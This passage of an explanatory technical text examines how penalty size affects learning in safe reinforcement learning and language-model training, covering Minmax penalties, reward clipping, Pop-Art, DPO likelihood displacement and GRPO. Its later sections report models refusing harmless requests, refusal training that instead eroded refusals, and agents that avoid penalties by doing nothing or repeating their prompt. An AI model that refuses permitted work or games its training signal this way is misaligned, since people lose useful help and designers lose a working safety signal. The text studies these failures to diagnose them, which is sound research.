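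Two properties of the environment limit how large this penalty has to be. The diameter D is the longest time, on average, that a policy can take to end an episode. The controllability C is the smallest non-zero difference between the failure probabilities of two policies. Suppose that all other rewards lie between R_min and R_max, a range that includes 0. A risky policy can then collect at most (R_max − R_min)·D more than a safe one. Its failure probability is higher by at least C, so a penalty of size p costs it at least C·p more. The safe policy is therefore better whenever

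p > (R_max − R_min)·D/C.

On the slippery ledge, crossing takes one step, earns +1 and has a 10% chance of a fall, while turning back earns 0 and is safe. The formula gives a penalty of 1·1/0.1 = 10. The exact threshold is 9, because crossing with a penalty of p is worth 0.9 − 0.1·p. With a 1% chance of a fall, the formula gives 100 and the exact threshold is 99. The penalty has to be larger when the agent must avoid smaller risks, so a designer who accepts a 1% risk can use a much smaller penalty than the Minmax penalty.

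Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that estimating the exact Minmax penalty is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every environment. Their agent instead approximates the bound from its own value estimates. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) reduce this to a short rule:

size of penalty = highest estimated state value − lowest estimated state value.

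The rule works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune. A new network's estimates are usually close to zero, so the penalties should be small early in training, when spillover probably spreads furthest.

However, the penalty p also affects the estimates that determine it. Suppose the highest value is 1, and in the worst state the agent falls into lava with probability q whatever it does. That state is worth about −q·p, so the penalty settles where p = 1 + q·p, or p = 1/(1 − q). This is 2 for q = 0.5 and 10 for q = 0.9. If the fall is certain, the penalty keeps growing. Spillover could also make the penalty grow. If the network wrongly estimates a safe state's value at −40, the rule raises the penalty to at least 40, and the penalty from the next fall then spreads further. If the agent uses the lowest value it has ever estimated, the penalty would stay large even after the network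 corrects the mistake.

### Small and large penalties beside the lava

The lava gridworld tests this trade-off. An agent starts next to lava and has to reach a goal. The researchers trained Q-learning agents with penalties from 0 to −5 and measured how often the final policies failed and how long training took to converge. With small penalties, the agents learned policies that entered the lava. Large penalties prevented this but slowed convergence. The penalty the agent estimated itself gave a good balance between avoiding failures and converging quickly.

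Noise is a likely cause of the slow convergence. Each accidental fall lowers an estimate by an amount proportional to the penalty, so with a larger penalty the agent needs more visits to average out the effect of chance. Spillover cannot be the cause, because these agents stored their values in a table, but an agent that used a neural network would have both problems.

The researchers also varied the slip probability, the chance that a random action replaces the one the agent chose. A relatively small penalty was enough without slips, but the agent estimated a larger one as slips became more likely. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that it learned a short or a long route depending on the slip probability. On the ledge, more slipping would instead lower the required penalty, because crossing becomes riskier while turning back stays safe. In the lava world, slips affect every route, so the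 agent's choice of route may change its risk by less, which would lower C and raise the bound.

In a harder version of PointGoal1, the navigation task with hazards, TRPO (a policy-gradient method that uses a neural network) combined with the estimated penalty failed far less often than TRPO alone, TRPO with an adjustable weight on costs, or CPO with a cost limit of 0. It also earned lower returns, partly because the reward encouraged moving straight towards the goal. CPO kept taking risky routes in this task, whereas it had stopped moving in the robot hand task.

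### Agents that are still learning

The Minmax guarantee applies to optimal policies, and an agent still in training does not have an optimal policy. A penalty just above the threshold leaves it little room for error. On the ledge with a 10% risk, a penalty of 9.5 makes turning back better by only 0.05, so an agent that overestimates the value of crossing by 0.1 will cross. A penalty of 100 widens the gap to 9.1. The wider gap protects against errors in learning the ordinary rewards, but less against errors from spillover, which grow with the penalty.

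In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that, for deterministic systems, some finite penalty is always enough and a larger one does not make the optimal policy worse. But they warn that a very large penalty can cause poor exploration and numerical problems when a learner uses a parameterised policy or value function, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

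The required size of the penalty also depends on discounting. If a fall becomes unavoidable 20 steps before it happens, at γ = 0.9 the penalty is discounted to 12% of its size when the agent makes the fatal choice. It has to be about eight times larger to have the same effect as an immediate penalty.

Some algorithms reward the agent for keeping its actions random, with a weight α called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty completely removes unsafe actions under these algorithms. The optimal policy chooses an unsafe action exp(−gap/α) times as often as a safe one, where the gap is the difference between their values. To reduce this ratio to one in a million, the gap must be about 14 at α = 1 but only 1.4 at α = 0.1. A finite penalty can still make the most probable action safe. In a small grid, a higher temperature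 also kept the agent further from a cliff without a larger penalty, because more safe actions are available away from the edge. The agent then took longer to reach its goal.

Researchers often set penalties by hand. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method with agents that lose either 1 or 1,000 points per violation. Its penalized quadrotor agents started from a policy that could already follow the reference path, to avoid poor exploration early in training. The effect of such numbers depends on the scale of the costs they multiply. When *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) lowered the cost of falling into a hole, it needed a larger penalty weight to get similar results.

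A larger penalty may also fail to make the agent keep a greater distance from danger. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), agents trained to avoid an obstacle with a radius of 3 cm were later tested on larger ones. When the collision penalty was raised to 5, the clearance and the rate of safe success were indistinguishable from those at the default penalty. Only one of ten agents still succeeded safely at least half the time at a radius of 5.5 cm. Adding a potential field to the reward produced a safety margin. An agent that already avoids every collision in training has no further incentive to stay farther away, however large the penalty is. The experiment tested only two larger penalties, one of them in just two runs, so an even larger penalty might have worked.

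A small penalty does not guarantee exploration either, as Malegaonkar and colleagues found in MysteryPath.

### Clipping rewards and errors

Reward clipping limits the size of a penalty. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the DQN, the agent received +1 for every positive reward and −1 for every negative one. This limited the size of the updates and let one learning rate work across several games, but the agent could no longer distinguish small rewards from large ones. A catastrophe worth −100 counts the same as losing a single point. On the ledge with a 10% risk, the agent would value crossing at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 instead of −9.1, so it would cross.

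A later version of the DQN also limited the TD error to between −1 and 1, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, explain. Clipping the error alone seems less harmful, because the full penalty stays in the target. But if falls are rare, it can hide them almost as thoroughly. At the ledge, the estimate V stops changing on average when

0.9·(1 − V) − 0.1·1 = 0,

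which gives V = 0.89. Successful crossings pull the estimate up nine times as often as falls pull it down, and no single fall can pull by more than 1. The agent therefore still crosses.

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that clipping rewards changed agents' behaviour in Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent with clipped rewards valued a ghost no more than a pellet, although a ghost is worth far more points. An agent that learned from the full rewards hunted ghosts and scored higher. But in Time Pilot, the agent with full rewards rushed to the next level by shooting a mothership, while the agent with clipped rewards followed a safer strategy and scored more.

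### Normalising the targets

To learn from full rewards, van Hasselt and colleagues propose Pop-Art, which rescales the network's targets during training:

normalised target = (target − μ)/σ.

μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the targets. Whenever they change, the algorithm also adjusts the weights of the last layer so that the network's unnormalised outputs stay the same. A penalty of −100 therefore remains a hundred times as large as an ordinary loss of 1, and the best policy does not change.

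The running averages adapt at a rate β, and the normalised target cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β) in magnitude. At β = 0.01, this bound is about 10, whether the penalty is −100 or −10,000. But the bound does not limit spillover in the original units, because the algorithm multiplies the network's output by σ to return to those units. In the two-cell model, which has only an output layer, an update at E would still lower P to −40.

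Pop-Art's benefit comes in the deeper layers. Without normalisation, updates to these layers grow with both the error and the output weights. Once the output weights have adapted to the size of the targets, both are proportional to that size, so the updates grow with its square. Making all targets 20 times larger would make the updates 400 times larger. Pop-Art removes this growth by dividing the updates by σ².

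One experiment resembles training with a rare catastrophe. A network learned to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into their values, but every 1,000 examples it received a target of 65,535. Ordinary training needed a small step size to stay stable when the large target appeared, and the network learned very little between large targets. Rescaling the targets without preserving the outputs allowed faster learning, but each large target made the estimates for the other numbers worse. Pop-Art performed much better than both. However, the rare example was much easier to tell apart from the others than a ledge is from the safe path beside it, because it switched on six inputs that no other example used.

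Across 57 Atari games, the typical gradient size varied by more than six orders of magnitude when rewards were not clipped, but by less than two with Pop-Art. Pop-Art matched or exceeded the score of the agent trained on clipped rewards in 32 games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended the method to actor-critic agents and also normalised their policy updates.

Many agents use an optimiser that limits the size of updates. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that one of these, Adam, seems to neutralise many differences in scale. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its gradients. With its usual settings, a single enormous gradient can move a weight by only about three times the normal step in that update. The average then stays high for many updates, so the agent may take longer to correct the values of safe states. The proportional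 growth of spillover in the two-cell example therefore applies to plain gradient descent, and only roughly to Adam.

### Adjusting caution from observed costs

A fixed penalty may be too small at one stage of training and too large at another. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore adjust the agent's caution as it learns. Their method, CAP, learns models of the environment and uses them to plan. It adds κ·u to the predicted cost of each action, where u measures the models' uncertainty. After each episode, it updates the weight κ according to

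κ ← κ + α·(observed cost − cost limit),

but never lets κ fall below 0. If the agent stays well within the limit, it becomes less cautious. Because the rule uses the real cost of an episode, mistaken predictions of danger cannot keep raising κ by themselves, as mistaken fear could in SAGE. But κ is the same for all states, so the rule cannot remove a mistaken fear of one area without reducing caution elsewhere.

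In 100 randomly generated gridworlds, CAP came close to the best possible policy and never exceeded the cost limit during training. Fixed weights were too low in some worlds and too high in others. Ma and colleagues also tested CAP on a running cheetah with a speed limit and on a car that had to use camera images to race without skidding. Fixed weights of 0 and 0.1 often led to violations, while a weight of 10 prevented the agent from learning either task.

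The next table compares CAP with two constrained algorithms that learn without a model. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps.

| Task and method | Training steps | Return | Final cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah (limit 152): CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |
| Cheetah: PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 |
| Cheetah: FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 |
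| Racing (limit 0): CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| Racing: PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 |
| Racing: FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |

PPO-Lagrangian also adjusts its cost weight during training, but in the racing task it scored worse than random driving. All of its violations occurred in the first 200,000 steps, and its return did not improve over the next 800,000. With a cost limit of 0, observed costs can never be below the limit, so this kind of rule can raise the weight but never lower it. The same is true of κ in CAP, but CAP multiplies κ by the models' uncertainty, which can shrink as the agent gathers data, so its total penalty can still fall. That may be why CAP learned to drive under the same limit, although it skidded in nearly half of its training episodes.

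## Language models: penalties that reach harmless requests and correct answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The model uses the same weights for every text, so penalizing one answer can change the probability of others, including correct answers and answers to harmless requests.

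Most of the training methods in this section have no value function and change the probabilities of answers directly, so a penalty cannot spread through bootstrapped targets, as the wrong values did behind the wall. But the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so lowering one answer's probability raises the probability of others, which may include answers the designer did not want.

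### Training a model to prefer "No" and getting "Yes"

Designers often train a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the weights to widen the gap

ln π(preferred) − ln π(rejected),

where π is the probability the model gives to an answer. The gap also widens if both probabilities fall and the rejected one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement.

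They produced it by running DPO on a single prompt, after a round of ordinary training on the preferred tokens. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

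Earlier work had attributed the effect to limited model capacity, answers of several tokens or the initial fine-tuning. The effect also occurred with a single prompt and one-token answers, which makes the first two explanations unlikely, and it occurred in models without the initial fine-tuning.

The cause lies in how the model scores tokens. It summarises the text so far in a list of numbers h, the hidden embedding. Each token has its own list W, and its score is the inner product W·h. The probability of a token is proportional to e raised to its score. The gap between "No" and "Never" is therefore (W_No − W_Never)·h, and training on the pair moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never. This changes the score of every other token z in proportion to

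W_z·(W_No − W_Never).

Suppose the first number in each list measures how negative a word is, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (2, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). "Never" is more negative than "No", so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h by (−1, 1), away from negative words in general. In the table, h starts at (1, 3), the token lists stay fixed, and these are the only three tokens.

| Stage of training | Probability of "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Ratio of "No" to "Never" |
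|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 79% | 11% | 11% | 7 |
| After one step | 50% | 1% | 50% | 55 |
| After two steps | 12% | 0.03% | 88% | 403 |

DPO counts both steps as progress because the ratio in the last column keeps rising.

Even without such similarities, a penalty tends to favour tokens that are already likely. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one token raises the score of each other token in proportion to that token's current probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a similar redistribution in ordinary logistic regression, so the effect is not specific to language models. In the paper's experiment, training Pythia-410M, a small model, on a standard set of preference pairs lowered the log-likelihood of the rejected answers by 26.35 and that of the preferred answers by 11.90. The paper proposes weakening the penalty once a rejected answer is very unlikely. *Displacement-Resistant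 Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the training objective instead. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls the problem critical.

### Refusals that turned into compliance

For answers of several tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of which pairs cause displacement. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all tokens of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

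CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺.

If the preferred answer has the edge cell's vector, (0.8, 0.6), and the rejected answer has the path cell's, (1, 0), the score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. If the rejected answer were twice as long, its sum would be (2, 0) and the score would be 1.6 − 1 = +0.6. Long rejected answers also tend to score high in real data, because the embeddings of different answers nearly always have a positive inner product.

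To test the measure, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each group. The probability of the preferred answers fell further in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest group. Ranking the pairs by the number of edits between the two answers, or by the similarity of their last embeddings, did not predict the fall.

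They then trained two models to refuse harmful requests. For each request, the model wrote two answers, and a refusal always ranked above an answer that complied. But the models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and DPO penalised one for being slightly worse than the other. Training lowered the share of training requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the share that Gemma-2B-IT refused from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

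In the bean-eating network, penalties for bad beans made the learner too cautious about good ones. Here, penalizing a cautious answer made the model less cautious in general. The training data contained no pairs with compliance preferred over refusal, so the model cannot have correctly learned this behavior from them.

Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rate fell again with more pairs, so this remedy discards most of the data. A second remedy keeps all the pairs and adds a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answer. It also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. The experiment didn't train either model to stay helpful, so some of the added refusals could be of harmless requests.

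### Wrong answers with correct steps

Reasoning models often learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no preference pairs. The model writes a group of answers to one question, often eight, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The algorithm then computes for each answer

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and makes all the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a share p of the answers is correct, a correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). With seven correct answers out of eight, these are +0.38 and −2.65. The only wrong answer gets a penalty seven times as strong as the reward for each correct one, at a stage when it probably shares many steps with them.

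Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how much these penalties limit increases in the likelihood of correct answers. For each mathematics question, they reset the model to the same starting weights, made one GRPO update and recorded how the log-likelihood of the correct answers changed. They then repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero. On two of three small models, the likelihood of correct answers rose much more without the penalties, and some answers that had become less likely with the penalties became more likely without them. Only the penalties differed between the two updates, so this comparison isolates their effect better than comparing fully trained models would.

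The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong answers were nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. It listed the primes correctly, then omitted 29 from the final set and answered 8 instead of 9. The penalty applied to every token of the response, including the correct list.

But on the third model, removing all penalties made some correct answers gain less, and full training without penalties gave an average score of 39.8% on five mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. Deng and colleagues therefore remove or reduce the penalty only for the tokens in wrong answers whose hidden embeddings and prediction errors most resemble those in the correct answers. In the primes example, these include "odd", "prime" and "intersection". Sparing the same number of random tokens helped the correct answers much less.

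The gains in test scores are less certain. The selective penalty raised all four models' averages across five tests by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But one of the tests, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so solving one more adds 3.3 points to that score and 0.7 to the average. That one problem accounts for most of the smallest gain. Most of the largest gain comes from solving five more problems on AMC, another short test.

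Penalties on correct steps can do more damage when the model uses tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that learned to answer questions with a search engine. All four models collapsed within 300 training steps under ordinary GRPO. In the one they examined most closely, correct answers began to lose probability at about step 60, while the reward was still rising. After step 120 their probability fell quickly, and the model began to write nonsense. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a correct search, which the algorithm penalised for the later mistake.

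Part of this is a failure to assign credit to the right step, which could occur without any similarity between texts. But the advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all eight answers opened with exactly the same search, the rewards and penalties on it would cancel. A correct search can therefore lose probability overall only if something else contributes. The paper's theory attributes such a loss to wrong answers to which the model assigns low probability but which it represents in much the same way as correct ones. This is a form of spillover.

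The remedy penalises any update that lowers the probability of a search or other action in an answer that was at least as good as average. With a weight of 0.2 on this penalty, training stayed stable in all four models, and the average score of the 7-billion-parameter base model rose from 0.35 to 0.48. A weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220. The remedy's success supports the explanation, but limiting harmful changes might also stabilise training that fails for other reasons.

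### Refusing harmless requests

Models also refuse harmless requests that look like dangerous ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built XSTest to measure this. It contains 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 harmful ones for contrast. A high refusal rate on the harmless prompts shows that a model is too cautious, but it doesn't identify the cause.

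One possible cause is spillover from training on harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which aims to reduce needless refusals, uses a formula for how one training step on a prompt x changes the model's predictions for another prompt x′:

change in log-probabilities at x′ ≈ −η·A·K·G.

η is the step size, G is the error signal at x, K contains the gradient products between the two prompts, and A accounts for the fact that the probabilities at x′ must add up to 1. K does the same work as the inner product between two states in a value network. The paper applies the formula to the first token of the answer, since whole answers make the calculation much harder.

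The effect could be strong. Suppose that a harmful request and a harmless one have the features of the edge and path cells, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and that the model at first refuses each with a probability of 5%, or log-odds of about −3. Training on the harmful request alone raises the log-odds of refusing it by 8, so the model refuses it 99% of the time. The log-odds for the harmless request rise by 0.8·8 = 6.4, so the model refuses it 97% of the time, although that request was never in the training data.

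The other possible cause is training data that rewards refusal of harmless requests. If human raters prefer a refusal to a useful answer about Python processes, or if a reward model trained on their ratings scores the refusal higher, then training directly teaches the model to refuse. Reducing interference would not help, because the mistake is in the labels.

A test of a finished model, such as XSTest, cannot separate these causes, because the model's training usually included both. The experiments on likelihood displacement come closer to separating them, because the researchers knew exactly which answers the training had rewarded. Razin and colleagues trained on one known pair at a time, and Deng and colleagues measured the effect of a single update from fixed weights. But both groups measured answers to the prompts they trained on, not refusals of other, harmless prompts.

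The same method would work for refusals. Researchers could train copies of a model only on clearly harmful requests and then measure how often they refuse similar harmless ones. Any increase must be spillover, because no label rewarded refusing a harmless request. Other copies could train on both the harmful requests and harmless ones with their existing labels. If these copies refused harmless requests even more often, the labels would be causing some of the refusals.

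Needless refusals are easier to correct than a maze agent's mistaken avoidance of safe states, because designers choose the prompts. They can train the model on harmless requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers is less reliable. If the model refuses a harmless request 97% of the time, a group of eight answers contains at least one useful answer about 22% of the time. In the other groups, all eight answers are refusals with the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

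### Agents that stop acting

When language models act as agents, designers often want to penalise particular actions, such as deleting files or calling a customer at night. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) warn that such a penalty must not become the main learning signal. In one experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters had to prove theorems, and a program checked each step. The model lost points for invalid steps and received no reward for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs, because it could avoid the penalty by attempting nothing. Three versions that rewarded progress and had no penalty kept learning in every run.

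This failure can happen without spillover, because doing nothing is the best policy when penalties are the only signal. A tabular agent would learn that policy too. In MysteryPath, by contrast, there was a reward at the goal, but the agents rarely found it.

An outcome reward doesn't always prevent the problem either, because it may not affect the update. If all the answers in a group fail, their outcome rewards are identical, and only the penalties distinguish them. Suppose that two of eight failed attempts break a rule and lose λ points each. The group mean is −λ/4 and the standard deviation is 0.43·λ, so the offenders get an advantage of

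(−λ + λ/4) / (0.43·λ) ≈ −1.7,

whatever the size of λ. Making the penalty smaller, which limits its side effects in a value network, does not weaken it here. On hard tasks, where most groups fail at first, even a tiny penalty can become the main signal as long as the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

Li and Shi therefore combine the penalty with the reward for completing the task and a credit for doing what the rule requires, such as checking a condition before acting. They also add a few scripted demonstrations so that the agent sees this behaviour early in training. Without the credit and the demonstrations, the agents did not reliably learn to both complete their tasks and follow the rules.

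On TerminalBench, where agents type commands into a real computer system, a model trained with a penalty for destructive commands committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for a model trained on outcomes alone. The penalized model had not become passive, since it took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with 4 for the other model. But both models completed few tasks (10% with the penalty and 12% without), so the experiment cannot show whether the penalty would hold back a more capable agent.

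In a simulated airline customer service task, a general rule to confirm before acting led the agent to avoid risky actions altogether, and its performance collapsed within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not cause this collapse, but agents trained with them earned no more reward on average than an agent trained on outcomes alone.

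Li and Shi also replaced the fixed rules with a language model that judged whether the agent had broken them. It caught every violation but wrongly flagged about 6% of acceptable actions. Agents trained on its judgments never completed their tasks, and by the end of training they still broke the rules about 0.94 times per episode, compared with 0.38 for agents trained on the fixed rules. If nothing else varies within a group, a false alarm is penalized at the same full strength as a real violation, which may be why a modest error rate did so much harm. Training on the fixed rules was not reliable either. Its average success rate was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one fully successful run out of three would give.

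These results need independent confirmation. Li works for Pine AI, which makes an assistant for phone calls and customer service, and according to the acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the human authors' direction. The theorem-proving results also varied widely. When the penalty was combined with a credit for progress, two of the three runs collapsed and the third reached a perfect score.

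### A model that repeated its prompt

*RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes what may be a similar retreat. Krishnan and Evans trained a model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles, and rewarded posts that resembled popular ones. Rewards were typically between 0.1 and 0.8. Copying the prompt, repetition, lack of variety and other faults each carried a penalty of 0.1 to 0.3, and a post could incur several at once. The model began to repeat familiar text and eventually returned its own instructions instead of a post.

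Krishnan and Evans conclude that the combined penalties outweighed the rewards and taught the model that any creativity was risky. They recommend keeping the largest possible total penalty below half of a typical reward. Their conclusion rests on a single observation without a controlled comparison, and they also suggest another explanation, that the model had seen the same formal instructions at every training step. They reduced the penalties and reworded the instructions together, so it is unclear which change helped the model recover. Their figures also conflict, because they give 0.85 both as the total that caused the problem and as the reduced total that solved it, and 0.85 is above even the highest typical reward.

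An earlier run suggests that a model can settle on a safe formula without any gain in reward. After about 100 steps, all eight posts in each group were identical and consisted of the article's title and a link. The rewards that Krishnan and Evans list for a varied group early in training and for a more uniform one shortly before the collapse both average 0.36. GRPO learns from differences between the posts in a group, so identical posts produce no gradient, which can explain why the model stayed in this state. Krishnan and Evans suggest that the model also sought the state for this reason, but the model was not rewarded for the absence of a gradient.
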